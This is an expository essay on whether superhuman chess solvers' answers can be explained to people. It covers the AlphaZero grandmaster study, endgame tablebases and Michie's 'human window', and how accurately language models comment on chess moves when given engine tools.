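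This is a realistic possibility because AlphaZero's play has general tendencies that a strong player would notice. Schut and colleagues mention that it attaches less importance to material, switches between the two sides of the board more readily, and does not hurry to finish a won game. They accept that the lesson may have primed the players to look for odd moves, but argue that players at this level look for them anyway. That may be right, but grandmaster 1 solved none of the 12 puzzles at first and five afterwards, which is a big change if he was already looking for odd moves.

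When Schut and colleagues taught networks, they trained some students on random positions, which was a suitable control. They could have done the same with people by showing a player AlphaZero's lines for positions unrelated to the concepts in the final test. A player could also have served as their own control if the last phase had included some puzzles on concepts the lesson left out. If the player improved equally on both kinds of puzzle, the lesson would have taught AlphaZero's general style. But with four players and about 50 puzzles per phase, even this design might not have given a clear answer.

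The numbers are small in any case. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because eight increases, three ties and two decreases with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, even if the changes were as even as possible. The improvement would then be at most about 2.8 standard errors above zero, not seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

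Almost half of the improvement came from grandmaster 1. Without that player, the score rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40.

Another difficulty is that a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a player could understand a position perfectly and still get no mark for choosing an equally good move. In one puzzle, AlphaZero played a pawn move that led straight to a draw. The grandmaster objected that it was the worst practical choice, because other moves also held the draw and gave White a chance to go wrong. In another drawn position, Schut and colleagues concede that several moves were as good as AlphaZero's, and they list the puzzle as a shortcoming of their method for finding prototypes.

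AlphaZero's preferences also depend partly on chance. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* compares four training runs on a common opening, the Ruy Lopez, where Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply 86% and 89%. A faithful explanation of why a network favours its reply might therefore teach a person nothing about which reply is better. The puzzles in the grandmaster study came from a single AlphaZero, and the filters do not check whether a network from another training run would have made the same choice.

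On the other hand, players who matched AlphaZero's move also had to explain it sensibly, which made the test harder to pass by luck. In the last phase, some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as a failure. Schut and colleagues suspect that these players had learned the idea but fell back on familiar strategies. So the scores may understate what players learned as well as overstate it.

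### Knowing an idea and calculating it

Even a player who knows the right idea may not be able to make it work. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises this objection using the 9.Bg5 puzzle. Provoking a pawn move with a bishop is an old idea, but whether it works here depends on a long forced line, and the only visible difference between winning and losing is one pawn on one square. The post suggests that grandmasters often notice the right concept but miss an important move in the variations, or struggle to weigh several ideas against one another. If so, the players missed the move because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, and teaching them the concept would help only a little.

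Some of the study's own examples support this. In one position AlphaZero kept the queens on the board and allowed what looked like a dangerous attack on its king, because it had a tactical answer three moves later. The grandmaster said they would have worried about the attack, and called the answer a very nice idea that was hard to spot. Schut and colleagues note that humans avoid such positions because they can't calculate as far, and that nobody can transfer computing capacity to a person. But they argue that a machine can use that capacity to discover ideas that people can learn.

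In other cases the obstacle does seem to be which plans people consider. In one game, White had an active queen and rooks on one side of the board, and most players would have continued to attack there. AlphaZero moved its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side, which was the only plan that kept White's advantage. A person could learn to consider switching sides without calculating any further ahead.

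One concept, playing for space while a pawn behind, also seems to have failed to transfer, perhaps for both reasons. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed some details of the plan. In a later puzzle, the same grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance on the edge of the board, because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook was badly placed there. To find the move, the player had to see that space was worth more than a pawn in this position, not just know that it can be.

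These two difficulties need different tests. One could test whether a player lacks the idea by giving a hint, such as "look for a plan on the other side of the board", without giving the move. Showing the player the first few moves and asking which side stands better could test whether they can't calculate it. If hints help players as much as AlphaZero's full lines do, the players mostly lacked the idea.

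### Who did the explaining?

Schut and colleagues gave the players positions and sequences of moves, and left them to work out what these had in common. This deliberately avoided the need to put a concept into words, and any mistakes that doing so might introduce. Chess teachers use themed puzzles in a similar way, except that here nobody could name the theme.

The method nevertheless did part of an explainer's job. Out of thousands of positions, it selected a few that exemplify the same direction in AlphaZero's internal state, which no human could have done by looking at the games. The program making the selection needed access to AlphaZero's network and search, but it did not need to play chess well. The grandmasters, who were much weaker than AlphaZero but knew more about chess than almost anyone, did the rest of the explaining. When they saw the line that followed a surprising move, they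 could often say at once why the move was good.

People learned from superhuman programs by studying their games before anyone examined how the programs worked internally. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, move 37 of their second game, that surprised both him and the commentators. Players still discuss it, though at first they could study only the move and the game that followed. In chess, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer* and identified habits such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues argue that this approach is biased, because people tend to notice patterns they already have words for.

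There is good reason to search AlphaZero's internal state for concepts, but nobody has shown that this teaches people more than studying its games. Kramnik worked out what successive versions of AlphaZero had learned from their games alone, and his account matched what the probes found. A direct comparison would give some players puzzles selected by concept and others the same number of AlphaZero's most surprising moves, with equal study time. The network experiments suggest that grouping positions by concept helps, but networks learn from examples differently from grandmasters, who already know a great deal of chess.

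Both groups would still see only the lines AlphaZero rated as important, but learners usually want to ask about the move they would have played. Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, to find out why it rejected their plan. They chose players at the limit of human knowledge because they thought nobody else would be able to learn the concepts, so they expect that less expert players may need something other than example positions.

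## Are there answers that no explanation can make graspable?

Some of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves seemed to grasp an idea but could not make it work, because it depended on more calculation than a person can do. A better explainer would not remove that limit. Chess endings with only a few pieces are a good place to look for such answers. Computers have solved them completely, so researchers can check a player's moves against the correct ones rather than against a stronger player's opinion.

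### A table of perfect moves

An *endgame tablebase* is a database that lists, for every arrangement of a few pieces, whether a player can force a win and how long it takes. A program builds it backwards from the end of the game. Suppose White is trying to win, and let $D(p)$ be the number of moves White needs from position $p$:

$$D(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if White has already won} \\ 1 + \min_q D(q) & \text{if it is White's turn} \\ \max_q D(q) & \text{if it is Black's turn} \end{cases}$$

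Here $q$ runs over the positions that the player can reach in one move. White picks the quickest win and Black picks the longest defence. The program first marks the positions that White has already won. It then marks every position from which White can move to a marked one, and every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a marked one. It repeats this step until a round marks no new positions. White cannot force a win from the positions left unmarked.

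A tablebase can also give a reason for each move, for example that one move wins in 41 moves and every other takes at least 43. This is true, and it is the solver's actual reason. But a person who hears it learns nothing about the next position, so it fails the test of being graspable.

An early tablebase covered king and queen against king and rook. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presenting it at a meeting in Toronto in 1977. His program had worked out what to do in each of four million positions. Chess players thought the side with the queen won easily, but according to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players repeatedly failed to win with the queen against the computer's perfect defence.

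They could learn, though. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat Thompson's program but failed to do it within 50 moves, after which a defender can claim a draw if nobody has captured a piece or moved a pawn. He studied the ending for about two weeks, tried again, and captured the rook in 50 moves, where perfect play would have needed 31.

### Two bishops against a knight

The next ending was harder. For over a century, chess players believed that a king and two bishops could not normally beat a king and knight. In 1851 Kling and Horwitz described a defensive formation, with the knight next to a corner square and the king beside it, that seemed to secure a draw. The British endgame specialist John Roycroft suggested that Thompson compute the ending, and they published the result in 1983. The bishops win from all but a few elementary or bizarre positions, although the longest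 wins take 66 moves.

Roycroft then tried to master the ending himself, as part of a project led by Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI research in Britain. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports the outcome and includes Roycroft's account. Roycroft was a strong player but not a master, and he had spent much of his life on endings. In an earlier test, on king and rook against king and knight, his play had matched a database move for move.

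In the first part of the new experiment, Roycroft began studying two bishops against a knight in October 1984. He could use any aid he liked except the database, from which he received only 12 lines of play. He then played against the database. In the second part, he could consult it as much as he wanted before he played again. For any position, the database gave him all the best moves and the number of moves left to the win.

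He divided a long win into five phases:

1. White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. Over about 14 moves, White forces Black out of the centre, and Black sets up the Kling and Horwitz formation.
3. In about eight moves, White reaches one of only four known positions in which Black has to leave the formation for good.
4. For more than 20 moves, Black tries to set it up again in another corner and often seems about to succeed.
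5. White wins the knight in another dozen moves or so.

A teacher could explain the first three phases and the last, since each has an aim and some positions to remember. Roycroft wrote that the fourth was at times characterised by "excruciating slowness and mystery". No textbook covered it, and he described what Black is trying to do but gave White no method for preventing it.

Michie and Hayes-Michie conclude that Roycroft achieved at least partial mastery of the ending but could not master all of it. This is fairly good evidence that how well a person can grasp an answer depends partly on the answer itself, because Roycroft had played another ending perfectly with the same kind of database. It is weaker evidence that this ending is beyond explanation, because the database gave him only moves and numbers, and nobody stronger than him was available to explain them. He had also chosen this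 ending because he thought it too complex for a specialist to master unaided.

Michie and Bratko (1987) used the ending to develop ideas about *knowledge synthesis*, in which a machine works out knowledge that people can use. In the later report, Michie and Hayes-Michie call a subject "ultra-complex" if no effective human concepts for it exist and experts could not construct any. They thought people could eventually understand such subjects, and planned to have a machine find the concepts and then teach them to experts. For this they wanted an ending even harder than Roycroft's.

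### Thirteen experts and a queen

They chose king and queen against king and two bishops, where Thompson's database had again contradicted the textbooks. Roycroft wrote to 13 masters and endgame analysts, including John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman. He sent each a perfectly played win of 71 moves and asked them to describe its main features, such as phases of play, and to suggest underlying principles if they could.

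Only three replied to the letters, and all asked to remain anonymous. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the task had put the others off, but there may have been other reasons.

The three experts disagreed about the structure of the same 71 moves. One saw recurring features, such as the queen suddenly moving far away to control an important square, but no phases. Another divided the win into 10 moves to free the white king, 33 to squeeze Black's pieces, and 28 to push them towards a corner, and compared the queen to a sheepdog. The third put the main breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60.

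The third expert also gave the most detailed answer. He recognised a defence that the Italian analysts del Rio and Lolli studied in the 1760s, in which the two bishops shelter their king near a corner. White's queen cannot win against one form of this defence, but it can if all five pieces stand one file further over. A student who learned the pattern by its shape would get one of these positions wrong.

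He doubted that the phases he described were really there. He wrote that the best players can hardly foresee more than a tenth of such a win, so a person who "translates" it invents short manoeuvres that the computer did not need. He found no pattern that would tell a player when to use each manoeuvre, and he suspected none existed. He said that to teach the ending, people would have to devise patterns, "real or imaginary".

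This is only one man's opinion, based on one line of play and some extra facts from the database, and he said more examples would help. But he was better placed than most people to notice a pattern, and the disagreement over phases is what one would expect if the readers had supplied the structure themselves.

He also thought that a player would benefit from knowing just that the queen wins unless Black reaches the old drawing position. Someone who knows this will keep trying to win where they might otherwise have agreed to a draw.

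### The human window

Michie's name for what the tablebase lacks is the *human window*. To use some piece of knowledge, a person has to be able to remember it and also to do the calculation it requires. If $m$ is the amount to remember and $c$ the amount to calculate for each decision, the knowledge is in the window only if

$$m \le M \quad \text{and} \quad c \le C,$$

where $M$ and $C$ are what a person can manage. Two bishops against a knight shows how a method can fail on either side:

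| Way to play the ending | To remember | To calculate at each move |
|---|---|---|
| Look the move up in the tablebase | about 250 million positions | almost nothing |
| Run the program that builds the tablebase | the rules of chess and a short program | the whole tablebase |
| Follow Roycroft's phases | five aims and some key positions | a few moves ahead, but this is not enough in phase 4 |

At one position per second, a person would need almost eight years without sleep just to look through the tablebase once.

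A method can lie between the first two rows and still not suit people. Michie (1982) compared three ways for a computer to classify certain chess positions: a program that calculated a lot, a look-up table, and a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about the position. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 had built the tree from examples in the table. Quinlan's best hand-written program was about 30% less efficient than the tree, and the gap grew to 400% on a more complex problem. ID3 compressed the table better than an expert could, but the comparison measured efficiency for computers. A tree that a computer runs efficiently may be too large or too arbitrary for anyone to remember.

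### Why a short description is not enough

An answer can have a short description and still be hard to explain. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an answer is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. By this measure a tablebase is very simple. The formula for $D(p)$, the rules of chess and a few instructions would fit on a few pages, and they are enough to generate all 250 million positions.

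The formula doesn't help a player, because it defines the value of a position by the values of the positions that follow it. Someone who applies it as written at the start of a 66-move win has to work through every defence to the end before playing the first move.

A measure due to Leonid Levin, another computer scientist, tries to account for this by adding the running time of the program to its length:

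$$\text{length in bits} + \log_2(\text{number of steps}).$$

But because of the logarithm, even a very long running time adds little to the measure. A trillion steps add only about 40 bits, the same as five more characters of text, though a person doing one step per second would need over 30,000 years to finish them. So the tablebase still counts as simple under this measure, and an explainer that looked for the shortest description would return the useless one. Conversely, a long list of examples may be easier to learn than the short rule behind it, if each example is easy to recognise.

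A short explanation can still require more calculation than a person can do, so the limit on calculation has to be a separate condition from length. Formal proofs shortened with commands that try every case have the same problem, because the commands shorten the text without reducing the calculation.

### Could there be a rule that nobody has found?

There may be a simple method for Roycroft's fourth phase that people have not been clever enough to find. Counting arguments can't rule this out. Ten pages of text hold about 240,000 bits, so they can express at most about $2^{240{,}000}$ different rules, while there are $2^{250{,}000{,}000}$ ways to mark 250 million positions as won or not won. Almost all such tables therefore have no ten-page rule. But a tablebase is not a random table, and it does have a very short rule, though a slow one. Computer scientists can almost never prove that a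 particular table has no rule that is both short and quick.

The evidence that people cannot grasp an answer therefore consists of failed attempts to explain it. A failed attempt is stronger evidence when the people who tried were skilled and had good tools. Roycroft was skilled, but he worked mainly from a list of moves.

People also need less than the tablebase contains, because a player doesn't have to win as fast as possible. With king and rook against a lone king, perfect play never takes more than 16 moves, and beginners learn a slower method that still finishes well within the 50-move limit. Browne had 19 moves to spare with his queen. With two bishops against a knight, the longest wins take more than 50 moves even with perfect play, so a simpler, slower method cannot work in those positions if the defender claims the draw.

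An explainer can simplify more when the task allows more inaccuracy. Physicists who studied machine-made detectors could remove parts and keep most of the sensitivity. But in phase 4 of Roycroft's ending, one careless move may let Black back into the formation, and White then has to start again.

A tablebase makes it easy to grade the rules an explainer proposes. A program can play by a rule against perfect defence from every position and count how many it wins. A second test would show whether people can apply the rule. If stronger and stronger explainers still found no rule that passed both tests, that would be much better evidence than one expert's failure that no explanation can make the answer graspable.

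### Rules that help and rules that harm

Researchers have done experiments of this kind on much smaller problems. Michie had distinguished three grades of machine learning. A *weak* learner improves its own predictions as it sees more data. A *strong* learner also outputs what it has learned as explicit rules. An *ultra-strong* learner can teach those rules to people, who then do better than they would by studying the same data alone.

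*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines a rule's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. This is close to what "graspable" means for a solver's answer.

Muggleton and colleagues used *inductive logic programming*, in which a program searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The rules described a relational concept, one that depends on how things are connected. "Grandparent" is a familiar example, because two people are grandparent and grandchild only if a third person is the child of one and the parent of the other. Participants in the study could not learn the tested concept from examples, but they could apply the machine's definition correctly once they had it.

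This is encouraging for explainers, because it shows that people can use some ideas they would not have found themselves. But the solver in this study was not superhuman. The concept was short and took little calculation to apply, so it was already inside the human window. The difficulty was in spotting it among the examples.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a machine's rule can also make people worse. A program learned rules for playing a simple two-person game, equivalent to noughts and crosses. Some people learned the game with the help of the rules and others learned it without them. The effect of an explanation is then

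$$E = \text{score with examples and the machine's rule} - \text{score with examples alone},$$

and the explanation is harmful if $E$ is negative.

Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two bounds, which resemble Michie's. The first limits how complex a rule can be for people to understand it. The second requires that applying the rule takes less mental work than solving the problem without it. People who studied rules that met these conditions did significantly better than people who learned alone, while people who studied a rule that did not meet them did significantly worse than people who had no rule.

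The second result is more surprising, since a learner could in principle ignore a bad rule. Perhaps people trust a rule from a machine and spend their time on it instead of working out the game, or apply it and make mistakes halfway through. Either way, a correct explanation can be worse than none. This matters for endings like Roycroft's, where an explainer could easily produce a true rule with hundreds of conditions and assume that the reader would benefit at least a little.

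Whether a person can grasp a rule also depends on what they learned before it. A later study by the same group, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), found that people understood more when they met concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some of them also rediscovered a divide-and-conquer strategy, which solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones. So $M$ and $C$ are not quite fixed, and an explanation may fail only because it came too early.

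All of these tasks are far smaller than a chess ending with 250 million positions. The experiments show that something like the human window exists and that an explanation outside it can do harm, but they can't show how many of a superhuman solver's answers fall outside it.

### New words for machine concepts

Another reply is that some answers look too complex only because people lack words for them. Chess players, for example, have one word, "fortress", for any formation that a stronger opponent cannot break into. Without it, they would have to describe the idea every time. If a solver uses concepts that have no names, an explanation in ordinary words may be long and vague even though the concepts are simple.

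Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for this view in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They propose *neologisms*, new words for machine concepts that people need to learn or human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good neologism must be general enough to use in many situations and precise enough to carry information. For example, "good move" is too general, and a name for a single position is too specific.

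Researchers have tested whether new words can help people communicate with language models. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One such word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. These tests show that a model can learn a new word and that people can use it to steer the model. But people already understand length and variety, so the tests don't show that a new word can teach anyone a concept they lacked.

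Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a similar attempt by Michie's group in the 1980s, using a program called CIGOL written by Stephen Muggleton. The group gave it two illegal chess positions, each with a white king on the c-file and a black king diagonally next to it. CIGOL asked whether every position with the kings on those two files and the rook on the same square was illegal, and the user said no. It then made up a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, labelled it "p39", and asked the user for a better name, and the user typed "adjacent".

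This procedure lets the user reject concepts that make no sense, but the user would probably also reject a useful concept that was new to them. CIGOL's example worked because "adjacent" was already a word. In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that rules with unnamed relations were harder for people to understand, even apart from the rules' complexity, so a label like "p39" is an obstacle.

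The study of grandmasters and AlphaZero, on which Kim also worked, comes closer to testing new concepts, but it gave the players positions instead of words. A direct test would give one group of players a name and short definition for each concept along with the positions, give another group only the positions, and compare how well the two groups solve new puzzles.

A name would probably help most with memory, since a player can store one idea instead of many examples. It reduces calculation only if a player can tell at a glance whether the idea applies. "Fortress" is useful in the queen ending because a player can look for the old formation, but that formation holds only on certain files. A player who knows the name still has to learn the exceptions or calculate them.

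## Can a language model explain moves it could not have found?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to put the reasons into words themselves, which few other players could have done. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who said in an interview that people can still disagree with engines but have lost the ability to explain why.

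Language models write fluently about chess but play far worse than engines and understand positions less well than expert players. A model asked to explain an engine's move often could not have found that move itself. Several research groups have tried to make up for this by letting the model consult an engine as it writes.

### Letting an engine choose the subject

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, developed a method called concept-guided commentary. An old version of Stockfish gives separate scores for named concepts such as king safety. The researchers use these scores as labels to find a direction for each concept in the internal state of Leela Chess Zero, an engine designed like AlphaZero. When a player makes a move, a program compares the position before and after it along every direction and ranks the concepts by how much they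 changed. The language model then writes its comment around the highest-ranked concepts.

Suppose a pawn move hardly affects material or mobility but makes White's king much less safe. A model working alone might praise the move for gaining space. With concept guidance, its prompt includes an instruction to write about the king. Here the model receives the engine's contribution as text, whereas *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a model connected to an engine's internal state.

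To evaluate the method, five chess players rated 250 comments on 50 moves. Kim and colleagues conclude from these ratings and a language model judge's scores that concept-guided comments are accurate, informative and fluent. The sample is small, and the ratings don't show whether a comment helps anyone play better.

Cui and colleagues measured that directly, with 100 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, Stockfish worked out the best moves for the player and the three strongest replies to each of them, which together form a small tree. A language model described the tree in prose, and another model then played the puzzle with the description in front of it. At each turn the opponent chose, from three strong replies, the one that the player handled worst, so a description of the main line alone was not enough. Stockfish evaluated the final position, and a formula from Lichess turned the evaluation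 into an estimated chance of winning:

$$W(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}},$$

where $c$ is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. A level position gives 0.5, and an advantage worth a knight (300) gives about 0.75.

Two models, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, took turns as explainer and player:

| What the player receives | Score when o3 plays | Score when gpt-oss-120b plays |
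|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the puzzle's concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Text by o3, from the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Text by gpt-oss-120b, from the concept names | 0.519 | 0.253 |
| Text by o3, from the engine's tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Text by gpt-oss-120b, from the engine's tree | 0.795 | 0.619 |
| The engine's tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Perfect play, for comparison | 0.877 | 0.877 |

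The weaker explainer did about as well as the stronger one when both worked from the engine's tree, because the tree already contained the moves. An explainer's own knowledge of chess mattered much more when it was given only the names of concepts, such as "fork", and had to supply the rest. The explanations that gpt-oss-120b wrote from concept names made o3 play worse than it did with no help. Those that o3 wrote helped gpt-oss-120b, but Cui and colleagues found that o3 had added its own move suggestions.

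This shows that a list of concepts can determine what a comment is about without making the comment true. It does not test concept-guided commentary as Kim and colleagues designed it, because the concepts here were themes that Lichess users had attached to each puzzle, and puzzles reward exact moves more than general understanding.

### Checking one claim at a time

*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACT-Eval, a system that checks whether the claims in a comment are true and whether the comment mentions what an expert would. It does not check whether the comment gives the engine's own reasons.

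They assembled 325 pairs of a position and a move. Of these, 75 come from a classic textbook, Irving Chernev's *Logical Chess*, and 50 from notes on the 2026 Candidates Tournament. Human experts reviewed a list of the points in the notes on each of these 125 moves. The other 200 pairs have no notes and come from positions where a program that imitates human players predicted that a fairly strong player would make a mistake. Each of these positions appears once with the engine's best move and once with the likely mistake.

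A language model receives the position and the move, and writes a comment as if it were teaching an intermediate player. ACT-Eval then works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the comment into claims, each with the moves that lead up to it, and splits each claim into smaller sub-claims.
2. The model that split the comment then acts as the judge and checks the sub-claims. It has to use at least one of more than 15 chess tools, which are small programs that list the squares a piece attacks, test whether a move is legal, play out a line or ask Stockfish for an evaluation.
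3. The judge compares the claims with the experts' points and counts how many points the comment covers.

Hebbar and colleagues work through a claim about the queen move Qe4. According to the comment, the move centralises the queen and creates two threats, because the queen attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. The judge checks three sub-claims:

- *The queen is now in the centre.* A tool confirms that the queen has moved from b1 to e4, so this is true.
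- *The queen attacks the bishop on b4.* Another tool lists every square that the queen attacks from e4, and b4 is not on the list. The two squares are in the same row, so a piece must be standing between them. The sub-claim is false.
- *The queen can invade along the e-file.* The same tool shows that a pawn on e5 blocks the way, so this is false too.

A claim is false if any of its sub-claims is false. In this comment, two thirds of the sub-claims are false and none of the claims is correct. The judge leaves out statements that no tool can test, such as a remark that a move "creates pressure".

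No step of this example requires skill at chess. A beginner with a list of attacked squares could reject the comment, although it would sound plausible to anyone who didn't look at the board.

### With and without the tools

Hebbar and colleagues tested four leading models from the first half of 2026, each with and without access to the chess tools while writing, and two smaller Qwen models only without tools. Each table cell gives the percentage without tools, then with tools.

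| Model | Wrong sub-claims | Fully correct claims | Bad moves detected (F1) | Expert points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 → 9.2 | 53.9 → 59.4 | 12.5 → 97.6 | 44.6 → 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 → 13.4 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 22.2 → 93.0 | 45.3 → 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8 → 7.5 | 74.3 → 74.1 | 22.2 → 50.0 | 58.2 → 60.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 57.1 | 23.3 → 64.3 | 30.1 → 57.2 |
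| Qwen3-32B | 44.1 | 24.7 | 40.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 22.0 | 27.6 | 13.9 |

The tools reduced the share of wrong sub-claims for every model that had them, and more than halved it for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. The small Qwen models mostly made mistakes about the board, such as putting pieces on the wrong squares. GPT-5.4 and Claude tended to go wrong several moves into a line when they had no tools. The mistakes that remained with tools were mostly about tactics, such as overlooking a defence.

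The share of fully correct claims improved much less. If a claim has $n$ sub-claims and each is independently wrong with probability $e$, the whole claim is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. This fits GPT-5.4's figures without tools if $n \approx 2.5$, since $0.78^{2.5} \approx 0.54$. By the same formula, about $0.908^{2.5} \approx 79\%$ of its claims should be right with tools, but only 59.4% were.

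One possible explanation is that models with tools put more into each claim, including many easy facts copied from the tools. These facts would lower the error rate without making the whole claim right. Another is that the judge also checks how the parts of a claim fit together, and a model can copy two true facts from the tools but wrongly write that one is the reason for the other. Either way, the fall from 22.0% to 9.2% probably overstates how much more a reader could trust the comments.

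The results are most striking for bad moves. Hebbar and colleagues used the Lichess formula to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the engine's best move. They counted a drop of more than 20 percentage points as bad and a drop of at most 10 as good, and left out the moves in between. Giving away a knight's worth of advantage in a level position lowers the chance of winning by 25 points, so it counts as bad, but giving away the same amount when ahead by the equivalent of ten pawns lowers it by less than 5, so it counts as good.

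This left 265 moves, of which 41 were bad. A comment that never criticises anything would be right about 84.5% of them, so Hebbar and colleagues used the F1 score instead:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of criticised moves that were bad and $R$ is the share of bad moves that the comments criticised. With tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 43 moves, including all 41 bad ones, so $P = 0.953$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.976$. Without tools it criticised 39 moves, of which five were bad. Picking 39 moves at random would have found about six.

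So GPT-5.4 on its own could not tell a blunder from a good move in these positions, but still commented on each one. With tools, it could use Stockfish to measure how much a move had worsened the position and report the result. Hebbar and colleagues therefore treat the improvement as evidence that models can use an engine's evaluation, not that they evaluate chess any better themselves. Gemini improved much less, to 50.0. The detailed percentages for Gemini and DeepSeek fit a set of about 20 bad moves, not 41, so these two models' scores are less certain.

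Models can also become more accurate without consulting an engine, by reasoning for longer. In *GameCommBench*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied commentary on chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends. On average, 25% of the reasoning in six models' analysis was correct when checked against the state of the game, compared with 78% for human commentators. On the two board games, longer reasoning raised the share from 21% to 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 25% to 36% for GPT-5.4, but made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

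Training also helps. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026; not the group behind concept-guided commentary) trained Qwen3-8B to predict legal moves, the position after a move and the engine's best move, and then to write commentary. Before training, when given a move and a position in the usual compact notation, the model could write out the resulting position only 3.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% when it saw the board as a diagram. The training reduced its share of wrong claims from 61.5% to 23.2%, while training on commentary alone reduced it only to 39.0%. The model still found the engine's best move in only about a fifth of positions, so much of the improvement probably came from reading the board correctly.

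### Finding the point of a move

The tools improved coverage, the share of the experts' points that a comment mentions, much less. GPT-5.4 stayed at about 44%. Claude rose from almost the same level to 58.3%, and DeepSeek rose from 30.1% to 57.2%. Gemini, already the best without tools, reached 60.9%, the highest coverage in the study.

Hebbar and colleagues give an example of what a comment can miss. White has its king on h1, bishop on g2 and queen on e7. Black has a rook on g5 and plays the queen to h4, giving check. According to the expert notes, the king has to go to g1, and Black can then capture the bishop on g2 with the rook, again giving check. The rook had been blocking the diagonal between the two queens, so once White deals with the check, Black's queen takes White's.

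One comment explained all this. Another said that the queen move forces the king to react, that the rook already controls the g-file, and that Black's attack is decisive. It also correctly pointed out that Black mates if White blocks the check with the bishop. Its claims are defensible and it rightly praises the move, but it scores zero for coverage because it never mentions the rook capture that wins the queen. A reader would learn that the check is strong but not what to play next.

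This difference makes sense given what the tools can do. A model can use a tool to check whether a queen attacks b4, but no tool identifies the most important fact about a position. An engine's main line often contains the decisive move, especially in tactical positions like this one, which may be why tools helped Claude and DeepSeek. The model still has to recognise which move in the line matters. GPT-5.4 used the same tools well enough to catch every bad move, but covered no more of the experts' points than it did without them.

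So an explainer can get most of its correctness from an engine, at least for simple facts and verdicts on moves, but the engine only partly helps it choose what to say. The second claim depends on how one reads the coverage scores. The points a comment is expected to cover for each move come from a single source, and a comment gets no credit for a different sound idea. Hebbar and colleagues don't report how many of one expert's points a second expert would mention. If the answer is about 60%, the best models already choose as well as an expert does, but only a test with human commentators could settle this. The textbook is also well known, so models may have seen its notes in training, which would inflate their scores.

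### Language models as judges

Expert players are slow and expensive as judges, so researchers often ask a language model to rate the comments. In GCC-Eval, a method from Kim, Goh and colleagues, a language model receives an engine's analysis and a human comment on the same move, and rates the new comment from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Hebbar and colleagues object that this is circular, because the judge may have the same gaps in chess knowledge as the model that wrote the comment.

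ACT-Eval and GCC-Eval both scored the same 500 comments by five models. According to ACT-Eval, at least half of the checkable sub-claims were wrong in 264 of the comments. GCC-Eval still gave 39.8% of these 264 a relevance score of 4 or more, and 25.0% a high completeness score. It gave one comment 4.9 even though two of its three main claims were false.

The comparison is a little unfair to GCC-Eval, because a false claim can be relevant to a move. Hebbar and colleagues also don't report how often GCC-Eval gives high scores to comments that are mostly right, so it may still partly separate good comments from bad ones. But anyone who took a high relevance score as a sign that a comment was sound would often be misled.

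A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that a judge needs tools. Hebbar and colleagues took 29 claims that four human players had all confidently marked as wrong. Their judge, GPT-5.4, missed 21% of these errors with the chess tools and 48% without them.

Even with tools, a judge needs some understanding of chess. One comment claimed that once Black's knight reaches c6, White cannot stop it from reaching b4. GPT-5.4 tried several replies for White and found that the knight could still go to b4 after them, but marked the claim as false even though this evidence supported it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second judge, looked at the pawn move that would stop the knight, found that it badly weakened White's position, and accepted the claim. The tools gave both judges correct information.

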